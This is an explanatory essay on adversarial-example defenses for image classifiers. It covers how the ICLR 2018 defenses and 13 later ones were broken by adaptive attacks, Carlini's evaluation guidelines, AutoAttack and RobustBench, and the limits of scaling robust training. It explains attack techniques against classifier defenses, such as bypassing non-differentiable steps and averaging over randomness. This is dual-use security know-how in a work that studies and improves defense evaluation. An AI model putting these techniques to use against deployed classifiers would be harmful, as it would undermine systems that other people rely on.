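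**Vanishing or exploding gradients** come from very long computations. If each of 1,000 steps shrinks the gradient by 10%, about $10^{-46}$ of it remains. The PixelDefend defense used a model of what normal images look like to "purify" each image before classification, and this purifying step involves a long computation. The attacker again pretends that the step returns its input unchanged.

The table gives the results for the seven defenses. The permitted changes differ between rows, so the figures are comparable only within a row.

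| Defense | Source of the bad gradient | Result in the original paper | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding, with adversarial training | Step without a gradient | 80% accuracy | 30% |
| Image transformations | Step without a gradient, some randomness | Over 60% accuracy | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | Step that misleads the gradient | Adaptive attack never succeeded | 2% |
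| Stochastic activation pruning | Randomness | Tested with a single-step attack | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Randomness | 32.8% accuracy | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Long computation | 46% accuracy | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Long computation | Attack fooled the strongest version under 5% of the time | 55% |

Thermometer encoding, which turns each pixel value into a string of ones and zeros, kept 30% accuracy only because its developers had combined it with adversarial training. Adversarial training without the encoding reached about 50%, so the encoding lowered accuracy. The developers of the method based on local intrinsic dimensionality, a statistic about how an image relates to its neighbors, told Athalye and colleagues that they had not meant it as a defense. Without it, the count would be six failures among eight defenses.

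Defense-GAN, which was only partially broken, rebuilds each image with a generative model before classifying it. Athalye and colleagues found adversarial examples that the generator could produce, which a perfect rebuilding step would have left unchanged. The actual step was imprecise and often changed them enough that they no longer fooled the classifier, which is partly why the attack did not fully succeed.

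Athalye and colleagues judged that the original evaluations were a serious effort, taking up about half of most papers. Still, several papers contained results that should have raised suspicion. In the thermometer paper, attacks transferred from another model reduced accuracy to 67%, while the white-box attack left it at 80%, even though an attacker who knows more about the model should do at least as well. The Defense-GAN paper allowed changes of any size, yet its attack nearly always failed on the strongest version of the defense. Someone who can change an image without limit can replace a 3 with a 7, so the attack must have been faulty. The attack on local intrinsic dimensionality also had no limit and never succeeded. A reviewer could have caught these three problems without running any code or inventing a new attack.

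The break is well supported. Athalye and colleagues first reproduced the original claims with the original attacks, then showed their results to the defenses' developers and published their code. One objection was that Athalye and colleagues had broken the parts of some defenses separately, not together. They admitted this and answered that combining weak defenses usually doesn't produce a strong one. The paper won a best paper award at ICML, according to a blog summary with the same title, *Obfuscated gradients give a false sense of security* (2018).

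Athalye and colleagues posted their paper on February 1, 2018, three days after the date ICLR had scheduled for its decisions. The conference opened on April 30, so authors presented defenses that had been publicly broken for almost three months. The attackers may have had about three months to work, much the same time as the reviewers, because ICLR makes submissions public during review and the deadline had been October 27.

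### Why adversarial training survived

Two of the nine defenses survived, and both used adversarial training. The important one was by Madry and colleagues, who had posted it in 2017. They trained the model to do well on the worst permitted version of each image:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\max_i|\delta_i| \le \epsilon} L(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y)\right]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over training images $x$ with correct labels $y$. For each image, an attack searches in many small steps for the change $\delta$ that raises the loss $L$ most. The developer then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered image, and repeats both steps throughout training.

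The finished model is an ordinary network with different weights. It has no rounding, randomness or purifying step for an attacker to work around, so the standard attacks run as intended and their results are informative about its robustness. The attack used in training also mattered. The thermometer model ended up weaker than Madry's partly because it was trained on a comparatively weak attack.

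Madry and colleagues also claimed less. On CIFAR-10, their model classified about half the images correctly under attack with a permitted change of 8/255. Athalye and colleagues reported that they could not break it. The other defense that survived, by Na and colleagues, claimed only 16% accuracy at half that change, compared with over 70% for Madry's model. A paper that claims little can survive re-evaluation more easily, but reviewers may find it less exciting.

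Adversarial training takes much more computation than ordinary training. If the attack takes seven steps, the developer computes about eight gradients for each training image instead of one. In a later talk, *Lessons Learned from Evaluating the Robustness of Defenses to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini named adversarial training as the first class of effective defenses and left a blank for the second.

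He also compared the field with cryptography, where an attacker should have about a $2^{-128}$ chance of breaking a cipher, and the cipher counts as broken if that chance rises to $2^{-127}$. In machine learning, a defense was considered good even if attackers beat it half the time.

Tramer, Carlini and colleagues broke another 13 defenses in 2020. Alex Robey of Carnegie Mellon University has since told Communications of the ACM that work on adversarial images had seen no significant breakthrough in five years.

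### Did the threat model matter?

In 2018 Justin Gilmer and colleagues objected that the standard threat model behind all this work, in which an attacker makes tiny changes to a given image, had little to do with real attackers. Someone who wants to get a banned photograph past a filter does not have to keep each pixel within 8/255 of its original value. They can crop the photograph, add a border or pick another one. The phishing pages that Apruzzese and colleagues later examined fit this objection well, since the attackers had mostly blurred or cropped logos.

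Researchers usually justify testing against small changes as a necessary first step. An attacker who can alter an image in any way can also alter it slightly, so a model that fails against slight changes cannot be secure against a less restricted attacker. In a talk on their paper, Athalye and colleagues conceded that the small-change definition of an adversarial example was incomplete. They thought the correct definition was any input that someone has crafted to fool a network, but this is hard to formalize. A fixed limit on the size of the change also makes a defense's claim precise enough to refute. Without one, Athalye and colleagues could hardly have said that seven of nine defenses had failed.

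The reply is sound if the aim is security against every possible attacker. It is a weaker reason to spend years on the same bound, because a model can get better at resisting tiny changes and remain just as easy to fool with a cropped image. A defense can also be useful without passing the test, as the query monitor that Eykholt and colleagues tested suggests. The small-change test did have one clear advantage for researchers who needed to publish, since it gave every new defense a number to compare with the last one's.

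## Evaluation guidelines and the reviewing problem, 2019 to 2020

In February 2019, a year after the ICLR defenses were broken, Carlini and colleagues posted *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a set of guidelines for writing and reviewing defense papers. The nine researchers included Athalye, who had helped break the ICLR defenses, and Papernot and Madry, who had built well-known defenses. Three of the nine later worked with Florian Tramer to test whether 13 newer defenses held up better. Developers had tested most of these more carefully than earlier defenses, but all 13 failed.

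### What the guidelines asked for

Carlini and colleagues asked defenders to state a precise threat model, release their code and trained model, and try as hard as they could to break their own defense. Running existing attacks with their usual settings wasn't enough, because researchers had tuned those attacks on older defenses. They also said that if a defender claims robustness only to changes below a certain size, an attack that uses larger changes may be useful research but does not break the defense.

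Random testing cannot replace this work. A model that fails on one input in a billion has about a 99.9% chance of passing a million random tests, but an attacker may still find an input that makes it fail.

Much of the document lists checks for catching a faulty attack. Several use the fact that some attacks must do at least as well as others. If a defender's white-box attack succeeds less often than a black-box one, as happened with thermometer encoding, the white-box attack is faulty, most likely because the defense hides the gradient.

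Another check is to double the number of steps the attack takes. If the attack then succeeds more often, the original run stopped too early and the reported robust accuracy was too high. Carlini and colleagues saw little point in limiting the number of steps, since few realistic attackers could run 100 steps but not 1,000.

Defenders should also raise the permitted change until accuracy falls to the level of guessing. For a defense based on error-correcting codes, published later that year, the developers reported nearly 40% accuracy with a permitted change of 0.5 per pixel. At that limit, by the gray-square argument, accuracy can be at most about 10%. The developers took the fall in accuracy at higher limits as evidence that the defense did not hide the gradient, but accuracy had not fallen far enough to show this.

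Finally, a defender who runs several attacks should count an image as safe only if it survives all of them. Let $c(a(x))$ be 1 if the model still labels image $x$ correctly after attack $a$, and 0 if it does not. With $N$ images and a set of attacks $A$, the number to report is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{x}\;\min_{a \in A}\; c(a(x))$$

Suppose one attack fools a model on images 1 to 40 out of 100, and another fools it on images 31 to 70. A table with one row per attack would show 60% accuracy for each. But an attacker can use whichever attack works on each image, which leaves 30% accuracy.

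Carlini and colleagues warned that a worthless defense might pass every check and that some of the strongest defenses, including Madry's, failed some. The first item on their list of severe flaws is a warning not to follow the list mindlessly. Some researchers did treat it as a form to fill in. *Learning to Defend by Learning to Attack* (2018), revised after the guidelines came out, has an appendix that answers them item by item. Under "State a precise threat model", the appendix lists things the method does not contain, such as a detector, and gives no limit on the attacker. Other answers are more useful, and mention a random search for adversarial examples and an attack designed for this particular model.

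### Thirteen more defenses

Tramer and colleagues chose 13 defenses that had been accepted at ICLR, ICML or NeurIPS and that each clearly illustrated an idea, taking only one defense per idea. They reported on every defense they had initially selected, not only the ones they could break.

Still, the 13 defenses were not chosen at random, so the result cannot give a failure rate for all defenses. Even if one defense in five were sound, a random sample of 13 would contain only failures about 5% of the time, so 13 failures would not rule that out. Because the sample was chosen for variety, it probably also has a larger share of unusual ideas, and a smaller share of plain versions of adversarial training, than the field as a whole.

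On CIFAR-10, the new attacks left eight of the defenses with 5% accuracy or less. Two others, one for images and one for speech recognition, were about as easy to fool as a system with no defense. The remaining three kept some robustness. The table shows six of the defenses whose old and new results are easy to compare. The permitted change is about 8/255, except for ensemble diversity, where it is 0.01.

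| Defense | What it does | Accuracy under the original tests | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-Winners Take All, with adversarial training | Keeps only the strongest signals in each layer of the network | 50% | 0.16% |
| Error-correcting codes | Combines networks that each sort the labels into two groups | 57% | Under 5% |
| Ensemble diversity | Trains several networks to disagree about wrong labels | 48% | 0% |
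| Mixup inference, with adversarial training | Blends each image with others before classifying it | 57% | 44% |
| ME-Net, with adversarial training | Deletes random pixels and rebuilds the image | 50% | 32% |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training | Adds a detector for each label | 30% | 11% |

Some of the remaining robustness came from adversarial training. The model used with Mixup inference reached 42.5% accuracy under attack without the blending, so the defense added almost no robustness. ME-Net did worse than adversarial training alone, which gave over 40% on the same kind of network. The teams behind 12 of the 13 defenses confirmed the new results to Tramer and colleagues, and the remaining team did not reply.

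The share of defense papers that included an adaptive attack had risen sharply. Tramer and colleagues put it at close to zero in the 2017 study of detectors, one third in the 2018 study of ICLR defenses, and "nearly all" in their own. "Nearly all" is generous, since only 9 or 10 of their 13 defenses (69% or 77%) had such a test. The count is uncertain because Carlini (2020), in *Are adversarial example defenses improving?*, counted three papers without one, while the two versions of Tramer and colleagues' paper together name four. The difference may come from EMPIR, a defense whose paper describes no explicit adaptive attack but whose code includes a way around steps without a gradient.

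This is an improvement, but the three studies sampled different things. The 2017 study covered only detectors, the 2018 study one conference, and the 2020 study a selection made for variety. It is also unclear whether the guidelines caused the change. One of the 13 defenses appeared at NeurIPS in 2018, before the guidelines existed. Four of the 13 had no explicit adaptive test, including two of the five from ICLR 2020.

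Most defenders had tried to attack their own defense, but not well enough. Often they reused an adaptive attack that had broken an older defense without changing it to fit the new one. ME-Net's developers, for example, correctly used the 2018 technique of computing gradients as if a hard-to-differentiate step returned its input unchanged. But ME-Net deletes a different random set of pixels each time it runs, and they computed each gradient using only one set. When Tramer and colleagues averaged over 40 sets, the accuracy of the version without adversarial training fell from 35% to 15%. Averaging was already a known technique, as were the others used to break the 13 defenses, whereas the 2018 breaks had needed some new methods.

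*Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) describes adaptive testing as a convention researchers were quickly adopting, but cites the 13 broken defenses as evidence that such tests guarantee little. No later defense has clearly replaced adversarial training. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) still counts it among the few defenses that withstand adaptive attacks, although it scales poorly to larger models, lowers accuracy on ordinary images and does not carry over to other threat models.

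### How one defense went from 48% to zero

Ensemble diversity is a good case to examine in detail because breaking it took little ingenuity. The developer trains several networks to spread their probabilities differently over the wrong labels, then averages their outputs. For a picture of a cat, one network's second choice might be a dog and another's a frog. This should make it harder for an attacker to push all the networks toward the same mistake.

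Nothing in this design hides the gradient, so a standard attack should work. The developers used several, including one that repeats the step

$$x_{k+1} = \text{Proj}\big(x_k + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla L(x_k, y))\big)$$

Here $x_k$ is the image after $k$ steps, $y$ is its correct label, and $L$ measures how wrong the model is. Each step moves every pixel by $\alpha$, and Proj moves any pixel outside the permitted range back into it.

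They ran 10 steps, each a tenth of the permitted change $\epsilon$. Ten such steps add up to exactly $\epsilon$, so a pixel that starts at its original value reaches the edge of its range only if it moves in the same direction every time. The attack had no room to correct a wrong turn. Tramer and colleagues started from the developers' own code and made these changes one after another:

| Attack | Accuracy |
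|---|---|
| Original settings | 48% |
| Steps three times as large | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| 250 steps, three attempts per image | 7% |
| A different attack on the images that were left | 5% |
| The same, repeated a few times | 0% |

The different attack starts from a heavily altered image that the model already gets wrong and moves along the boundary between right and wrong answers toward the original image. It did not exist when the developers published their paper, but they could have reached 7% with the attack they already had by changing three settings and using about 75 times as much computation per image.

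The developers' results also contained clues. At a permitted change of 0.02, the ensemble appeared to beat an adversarially trained model by 30.4% to 27.8%, a surprising result that the main text did not discuss. An attack that started at the original image also tended to do better than a nearly identical one that started at a random point within the range. The short steps may explain this, since a pixel that starts on the wrong side has up to twice as far to go. The developers had run many attacks, but three were so similar that if one failed, the others probably would too.

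### Too few expert reviewers

Carlini's post gives three reasons why leading conferences kept accepting broken defenses. Testing a defense is difficult, especially for machine-learning researchers who are not used to thinking like attackers. Qualified reviewers are scarce, and authors gain nothing by breaking their own defense. Carlini presents these as his own impressions, though he had spent years on the problem by then.

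He estimated that each of the most recent ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS conferences had received between 50 and 100 defense papers. To see what a shortage of experts could do at that scale, assume 75 submissions with three reviewers each, and assume that one reviewer in three is an expert on testing defenses. If the conference assigns reviewers at random, the number of papers that no expert reads is

$$75 \times \left(\frac{2}{3}\right)^3 \approx 22$$

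About 33 more papers would have one expert, whom the other two reviewers could outvote. Only about 19 would have an expert majority.

Nobody has measured these inputs, and the result depends heavily on them. If half of all reviewers were experts, about 9 papers would have no expert reviewer, and if only one in five were, about 38 would have none. Area chairs also try to match papers with suitable reviewers, which should help, but authors can resubmit a rejected paper. Under the original assumptions, a paper sent to three conferences in turn has about a 65% chance of getting at least one panel without an expert.

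If a conference accepted a quarter of the 22 papers, it would publish five or six defenses that no expert had read. This fits Carlini's view that a few broken defenses will always get in by luck.

More experts would solve only part of the problem, because a reviewer rarely has time to break a defense. Carlini wrote that he and his three coauthors spent two months on the 13 defenses. If they all worked on nothing else, each defense took two to three weeks of an expert's time. Released code saves some of this work. In the 2018 study, the researchers spent five times as long rebuilding the defenses as attacking them.

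An expert can still look for warning signs, and at least 7 of the 13 papers had some in their published results. The speech defense paper reported that an attacker with no limit on changes sometimes failed. Mixup Inference reported that its adaptive attack did barely better than one that ignored the defense. Another paper claimed over 75% accuracy on handwritten digits after an attacker had changed 55 pixels, although earlier research had found that changing 25 can be enough to alter what a person sees. A reviewer who knew the 2019 checks could have questioned all three results without running any code.

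### Why an honest author can test too weakly

Carlini did not think defenders deliberately ran bad tests. A researcher who has spent six months on a defense has limited time left to build a stronger attack, reviewers may not demand one, and the best possible outcome of building it is a negative result that is hard to publish.

Developers will also probably look for a bug that makes their defense look weak, but they have no obvious reason to look for one that makes the attack fail, because the defense then seems to work. Carlini and colleagues observed that attacks very often fail only because someone has applied them incorrectly. In one of the 13 papers, the developers had written their own version of a standard attack and left out the sign in the formula above. The size of each step then depended on the size of the gradient, which can be 0.00001 or less when the classifier is confident,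 so the attack barely changed the input. The developers later told Tramer and colleagues that they had left the sign out on purpose.

Trial and error can mislead a careful researcher too. Someone who tries 12 versions of a useless defense may get one past a weak test by luck, much as an attack researcher who tries 12 ideas will probably find one that works. *Obfuscated gradients give a false sense of security* had already proposed a remedy, which is to finish the defense before designing an adaptive attack against it. The paper compares this final attack to the test data that machine-learning researchers hold back until training is over. If the researcher then changes the defense, the attack has to change too.

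Asymmetrical adversarial training is the most sobering example, because its developers did nearly everything right. Tramer and colleagues at first expected it to withstand attack. The defense has an ordinary classifier and one detector for each label. If the classifier outputs "dog", the dog detector scores the image, and the defense rejects it if the score is too low.

The developers designed an attack for this system. It first made the classifier give a wrong label, and then raised

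$$\max_{i \neq y} h_i(x')$$

where $h_i$ is the score from the detector for label $i$ and $y$ is the correct label. This sounds reasonable, but only the detector for the predicted label matters. If the classifier has switched from "cat" to "dog", the attack may work on the frog detector because its score happens to be highest, and the dog detector can still reject the image.

Tramer and colleagues targeted each of the nine wrong labels in turn, making the classifier output that label and raising the score of the matching detector. With the detectors set to reject 5% of ordinary images, accuracy under attack fell from 30% to 11%. More steps and attempts lowered it by only about one more percentage point. The defense was simple and showed no sign of a hidden gradient, unlike the defenses Carlini had complained about in his post, which kept failing in the same way, often by obstructing the gradient.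 The developers of this defense had aimed their own attack at slightly the wrong goal, a mistake few reviewers would have noticed.

### The same incentives elsewhere in machine learning

Other researchers were complaining about weak experiments throughout machine learning at the time. A 2018 NeurIPS workshop, *Critiquing and Correcting Trends in Machine Learning*, invited criticism of the field's datasets, standards of evidence and publication models.

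Lipton and Steinhardt (2018), in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, gave an account much like Carlini's. They suspected that the field had grown faster than its supply of experienced reviewers, and that researchers were chasing citations, press attention and investment. They called their explanation speculative. In their view, reviewers also find it hard to reject a flawed paper with strong numerical results. If they do, the authors can submit it elsewhere, where reviewers may miss the flaw.

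They thought that inexperienced reviewers were easily impressed by complicated methods and mathematics, and Lipton recalled an experienced colleague telling him that a paper needed more equations. Some of the 13 defenses had this kind of complexity. Tramer and colleagues found that one paper contained many proofs that had little to do with the defense it proposed. Another defense combined four scores for each label, but only one of them made much difference.

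Lipton and Steinhardt's best evidence concerns language models. Researchers had credited several gains to new network designs, but Melis and colleagues showed that the gains came from more careful tuning. When they tuned every design equally, one that had hardly changed since 1997 performed best. The failure of ensemble diversity is similar, since researchers again put too little effort into tuning what they hoped to beat, in this case an attack. But the error is worse for a defense. A poorly tuned older model exaggerates a new model's advantage without changing the new model's own score, whereas a poorly tuned attack makes the defense's own score wrong.

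Lipton and Steinhardt suggested that reviewers ask whether they would have accepted a paper if its authors had done a worse job. For defenses, the answer would often be yes. A developer who reports 48% accuracy against a 10-step attack has a more publishable paper than one who runs a 250-step attack three times and reports 7%.

They also considered the objection that a fast and careless field may make more progress than a slow and careful one. In economics, high standards can mean a single paper takes years to publish. They replied that better standards often require only a few more days of experiments. Those extra days would have been enough to expose the flaws in ensemble diversity, though probably not in asymmetrical adversarial training, where the defenders needed a better idea. A careless field also depends on someone correcting its mistakes later. In 2019, Carlini and colleagues estimated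 that arXiv had only one paper that set out to re-evaluate earlier defenses for every ten defense papers.

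## Standard benchmarks and whether strict tests discouraged defense research

Tramer and his three colleagues needed two months to break 13 defenses, which was too slow to keep up with the number of new ones. In March 2020, Croce and Hein introduced AutoAttack, a test that took less work, in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. They had found that even researchers who tried to follow the 2019 guidelines could evaluate a defense incorrectly, and they blamed the lack of a test that works on every defense without new settings.

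### How AutoAttack works

AutoAttack runs four attacks in sequence, each only on the images for which the earlier attacks found no adversarial example. An image counts as safe only if all four attacks fail on it.

The first two attacks take repeated steps along the gradient. Ensemble diversity's developers ran the same kind of attack, but with steps that were too short. AutoAttack sets the step size itself. It takes up to 100 steps, starting with steps twice the size of the largest permitted change to the image. After steps 22, 41 and 57, and then at shorter intervals, it checks how many of the latest steps raised the loss. If fewer than three quarters did, or if the search has stalled, it halves the step size and returns to the best image so far.

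These two attacks differ in the number they try to raise. One uses the standard loss, which can fail on very large logits, as it did with defensive distillation. The other uses a ratio that Croce and Hein designed to avoid this problem:

$$-\,\frac{z_y - \max_{i \neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

Here $z_y$ is the logit of the correct label, and $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest logits. Suppose a picture of a cat gets logits of 5 for "cat", 3 for "dog" and 1 for "frog". The ratio is −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1), or −0.5, and multiplying every logit by 100 doesn't change it. It becomes positive once a wrong label has the highest logit. AutoAttack uses a variant of this ratio to target nine wrong labels in turn.

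The third attack, FAB, searches for the smallest change that produces a wrong label. The fourth, Square Attack, makes random changes and needs only the model's scores, so a defense can't stop it by hiding the gradient.

Croce and Hein used the same settings for these attacks in all their experiments, so AutoAttack needs no tuning. This saves work and means that defenders, who gain nothing from making the attack stronger, do not choose its settings.

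Using a mix of attacks matters because a single attack can fail badly. One model had 89% accuracy against the first attack and 0% against the second. On k-Winners Take All, one of the 13 defenses from 2020, FAB did not lower the model's accuracy at all, while Square Attack alone cut it from 79% to 20%.

### What happened to published figures

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 models without random components, nearly all from papers at leading conferences. For 48 of them, robust accuracy was lower than the published figure. The median drop was about 4 percentage points, but 13 models lost more than 10 points and 8 lost more than 30. The exception was a model whose developers had tested it with 180 restarts of a 200-step attack, and AutoAttack came within 0.03 points of their result. Croce and Hein also adapted AutoAttack to defenses with random components, and all nine results were lower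 than the published ones, seven of them by more than 10 points.

The new figures also changed the ranking. Among the 25 CIFAR-10 models tested at 8/255, the two with the highest published robust accuracy had claimed 68.7% and 66.9%. Under AutoAttack they scored 36.5% and 26.9%, ranking 17th and 22nd, well behind Madry's 2018 model at 44.0%. The best model under AutoAttack scored 59.5%, and a researcher who had honestly reported that number in 2019 would have seemed far behind the state of the art.

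The guidelines had warned defenders not to rely on a fixed set of attacks, and AutoAttack is such a set. Croce and Hein therefore called it a minimum test for new defenses. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles (2022)* later replaced the hand-picked set with one that a program assembles from similar parts, but RobustBench, the best-known leaderboard of defenses, still uses AutoAttack.

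### RobustBench and what it leaves out

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) introduced a leaderboard of defenses a few months after AutoAttack. An earlier site, RobustML, relied entirely on volunteers to attack the defenses it listed, and they did not do so often enough. RobustBench's organizers instead start by running AutoAttack on each defense themselves. Anyone may then submit a stronger attack, and a separate column shows each defense's lowest accuracy under any attack so far.

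To enter, developers need a public paper and must share the trained model with the organizers, though not necessarily with the public. The organizers exclude three kinds of defense:

- models whose gradient is generally zero, for example because they round their inputs
- models with random components
- models that solve an optimization problem each time they classify an image

These rules would have kept out most of the ICLR 2018 defenses that Athalye and colleagues broke. Croce and colleagues justified the rules by noting that no standard attack works reliably on the excluded models, so each would need its own adaptive attack. Random components also change what robust accuracy means, because the same image can get different labels on different runs. The group admitted that the rules might bias the leaderboard and promised to relax them if reliable standard tests appeared.

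AutoAttack can also overestimate the robustness of models that meet the rules. k-Winners Take All had a published accuracy of 52.4%, which AutoAttack reduced to 18.5%. Croce and colleagues noticed that Square Attack was much more effective than the gradient-based attacks, a warning sign described in the 2019 guidelines. They ran Square Attack 30 times instead of once, and accuracy fell to 7.4%. AutoAttack now prints a warning whenever Square Attack lowers accuracy more than 0.2 points below the other three attacks' result.

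A defense from NeurIPS 2021 nearly set a false record when it scored 71.3% under AutoAttack, almost 5 points above the best result at the time. Its developers had built it on top of an existing model, and adversarial examples made for that model lowered its accuracy to 64.2%.

### From 44% to 75%

The table shows the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, measured with AutoAttack or, where available, a stronger test. The last two records come from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) and *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024).

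| Date | Main change | Best robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Madry's adversarial training | 44.0% |
| 2019 | Extra images without labels | 59.5% |
| October 2020 | Larger network, also with extra images | 65.9% |
| March 2021 | New ways of varying the training images | 66.6% |
| 2023 | 50 million artificial images | 70.7% |
| 2023 | Redesigned network, same number of artificial images | 71.1% |
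| April 2024 | Larger network and 500 million training samples | 73.7% |
| June 2024 | A step added to the finished April model | 75.3% |

All of these models use adversarial training. Researchers reached about 53% without extra images by changing the loss or stopping training before the model overfitted, so roughly 9 of the first 15 points gained came from better training methods and 6 from extra images.

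After that, most of the gains came from more training data and larger networks. The October 2020 model scored 65.9% with extra images, but the same network trained without them scored 57.1%. A smaller network with the extra images scored 62.8%. The images therefore added almost 9 points and the larger network about 3. The 2023 jump came from better image generators, which other researchers had developed for their own purposes. The redesigned network that followed added only 0.4 points.

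Bartoldson and colleagues gained partly by using computation more efficiently. They found that the previous record holders had trained too large a network on too few images. With the same amount of computation, a network less than a third as large scored 71.6%, 0.9 points better than the 2023 model they compared it with. They needed more computation to reach 73.7%.

By this rough count, about 18 of the 31 points gained since 2018 came from data and size, and about 13 came from new methods. Most of the gain from methods came before AutoAttack. The split is inexact because several papers changed more than one thing, and training on artificial images was a good idea in itself.

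The latest record is mainly due to an idea. Amini and colleagues took the finished 73.7% model and changed the numbers that pass between its layers. If $a$ is such a number, $\mu$ its average over the training images and $\sigma$ its standard deviation, the new step outputs

$$a' = \begin{cases}\mu & \text{if } |a-\mu| \le \alpha\sigma\\ a & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

If the average is 0.2, the standard deviation is 0.4 and $\alpha = 0.25$, every value between 0.1 and 0.3 becomes 0.2. Amini and colleagues reasoned that such small deviations carry little information about the label but that an attacker can still exploit them. They searched for the $\alpha$ that gave the best robustness without hurting ordinary accuracy. The step takes almost no computation and added 1.6 points.

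Some of this 1.6-point gain could come from hindering the attack, because the new step has no gradient wherever it flattens a value, much like the rounding in thermometer encoding. Square Attack does not need the gradient, so a large error is less likely. But the gain is small, and a natural check would be an adaptive attack that treats the step as if it returned its input unchanged.

### Why further gains say less

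Bartoldson and colleagues also tried to predict how far this approach could go. They trained networks of eight sizes on up to 100 million artificial images and fitted a formula for the loss under attack:

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

$N$ is the number of weights in the network, $D$ is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants they estimated (this $\alpha$ is unrelated to the one above). As the network and the dataset grow, the first two terms shrink toward zero, but $E$ remains. In the full version, $B$ and $E$ also depend on the quality of the artificial images. Even with perfect images, the formula predicts that accuracy levels off at about 90%.

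Reaching that level would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of 2024. Their record model used a little over $10^{21}$, so gaining the remaining 17 points would take nearly a billion times as much computation. Predictions this far beyond the data could easily be wrong, and they hold only if the training method stays the same. Amini and colleagues beat the record two months later with hardly any extra computation. Still, given the estimate, scaling up current methods is very unlikely to solve the problem.

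Bartoldson and colleagues then asked why accuracy would level off below 100%. AutoAttack had fooled their model on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three members of the team, along with the language model GPT-4, tried to label the altered versions of those images. Assuming people would label all the other images correctly, the three humans would have averaged 90.5% over the whole test, very close to the predicted ceiling.

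They judged 727 of the altered images invalid because the original label no longer fit. Some had become unrecognizable, and others now looked like a different animal or object. If an altered image of a horse now looks like a bird to people, a model that labels it a bird is still marked wrong. Without the invalid images, the model's score rises from 73.7% to 79.5% and the human estimate rises to 96.5%.

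The study was small, with three raters from the research team, and it used images that had fooled this particular model. The result still casts doubt on the benchmark's assumption that changes within the 8/255 limit leave the correct label unchanged. If about 7% of the test images can become invalid, a gain of one or two points could partly come from matching labels that no longer fit the images.

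The benchmark is saturated in this second sense because further gains reveal little about the underlying problem. Models still have room to improve on it, since an attacker can fool the best one on a quarter of the images. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) found 98 models on this leaderboard in July 2026, none published after 2024, and the record was still 75.28%. The lack of newer entries may mean that nobody could do better, or that people had stopped submitting.

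Bunzel also measured how much less accurate robust models are on ordinary images, which robust accuracy does not capture. The record model is right on 93.6% of these images, while the best model trained without any defense reaches 99.5%. Across all 98 models, the average gap was 12 points. It fell to about 7.6 points when Bunzel compared each robust model with an ordinary one of the same or a similar design. A company that rarely faces attacks may prefer an ordinary model even to a high-ranking robust one.

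New defenses of this kind still appear, and small gains now depend on details of the test. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword (2026)* reports results on a quarter of the test images and omits FAB, which it describes as weak against these models. The paper acknowledges that its figures are about half a point higher than the leaderboard's. It tests the models it compares against in the same way, so the comparison may be fair, but half a point is more than the redesigned network gained in 2023.

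### The complaint about scope

The idea that strict norms drove people out of defense research comes partly from Carlini's 2020 post. In his view, the biggest problem with how conferences chose defenses was that they accepted only those claimed to work under every threat model, preferably with very high accuracy, and rejected good papers that dealt with a more limited attacker. He thought this was backward, because a paper that claims strong results against every attacker is almost always wrong, and he wanted reviewers to accept small advances done well.

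Suppose a conference receives 100 defenses. Sixty make narrow claims that are true, and 40 make sweeping claims, of which 2 are true. If reviewers reject all the narrow papers and three quarters of the false sweeping ones, they accept 2 sound defenses and 9 or 10 broken ones. About four out of five published defenses are then broken, even though most of the submissions were sound. Researchers who notice this will probably either exaggerate their claims or work on something else.

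Carlini objects to the demand for broad scope, not to strict testing. Strict tests remove false claims, including sweeping ones, while a demand for broad scope removes modest claims even if they are true. AutoAttack made strict testing easier but did nothing about the demand for broad scope. RobustBench may have made that demand worse, since it assumes an attacker who knows everything about the model. The query monitor that Eykholt and colleagues tested, which slows attackers down without stopping them, could not be listed there.

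### Evidence for discouragement

Strict testing also takes more work for some researchers than for others. Someone who modifies adversarial training can run AutoAttack with two lines of code, but someone who invents a defense with random components has to design an adaptive attack for it, which can take weeks. That defense also can't get a leaderboard rank. It would be rational to choose the first project, even if the second were more likely to produce something new.

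Computation is probably a smaller obstacle than it looks. Bartoldson and colleagues calculate that $10^{21}$ operations take about a month on one leading chip at full theoretical speed. A real run is slower, and their whole project used more than ten times as much computation, but a well-equipped university group could manage it.

The number of works adding defenses to the leaderboard fell after 2020, which also fits the idea that strict tests discouraged research. In early 2024, the CIFAR-10 list at 8/255 included models from 18 works dated 2019, 21 dated 2020, 11 dated 2021, 8 dated 2022 and 4 dated 2023. The drop began before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, so the shift to language models cannot explain all of it.

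However, this is a poor count of defense research. Croce and Hein gathered many of the early models themselves for their 2020 study, while later entries depended more on developers submitting them. A developer whose model would rank 40th has little reason to submit it. The list also omits the types of defense that the benchmark excludes. Zhang's yearly counts are not enough to answer the question either, because they miss many recent papers.

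Carlini, Zhang, and Eykholt and colleagues provide some testimony, but it is mostly secondhand. It does not include a group of former defense researchers explaining why they quit.

### Evidence against it

The simplest objection is that the new norms mostly removed false claims. The two models whose scores fell from 68.7% to 36.5% and from 66.9% to 26.9% had set a target that honest researchers could not reach. Without a common test, a researcher with a real improvement from 57% to 60% would have had trouble publishing it, so strict testing may have encouraged that researcher.

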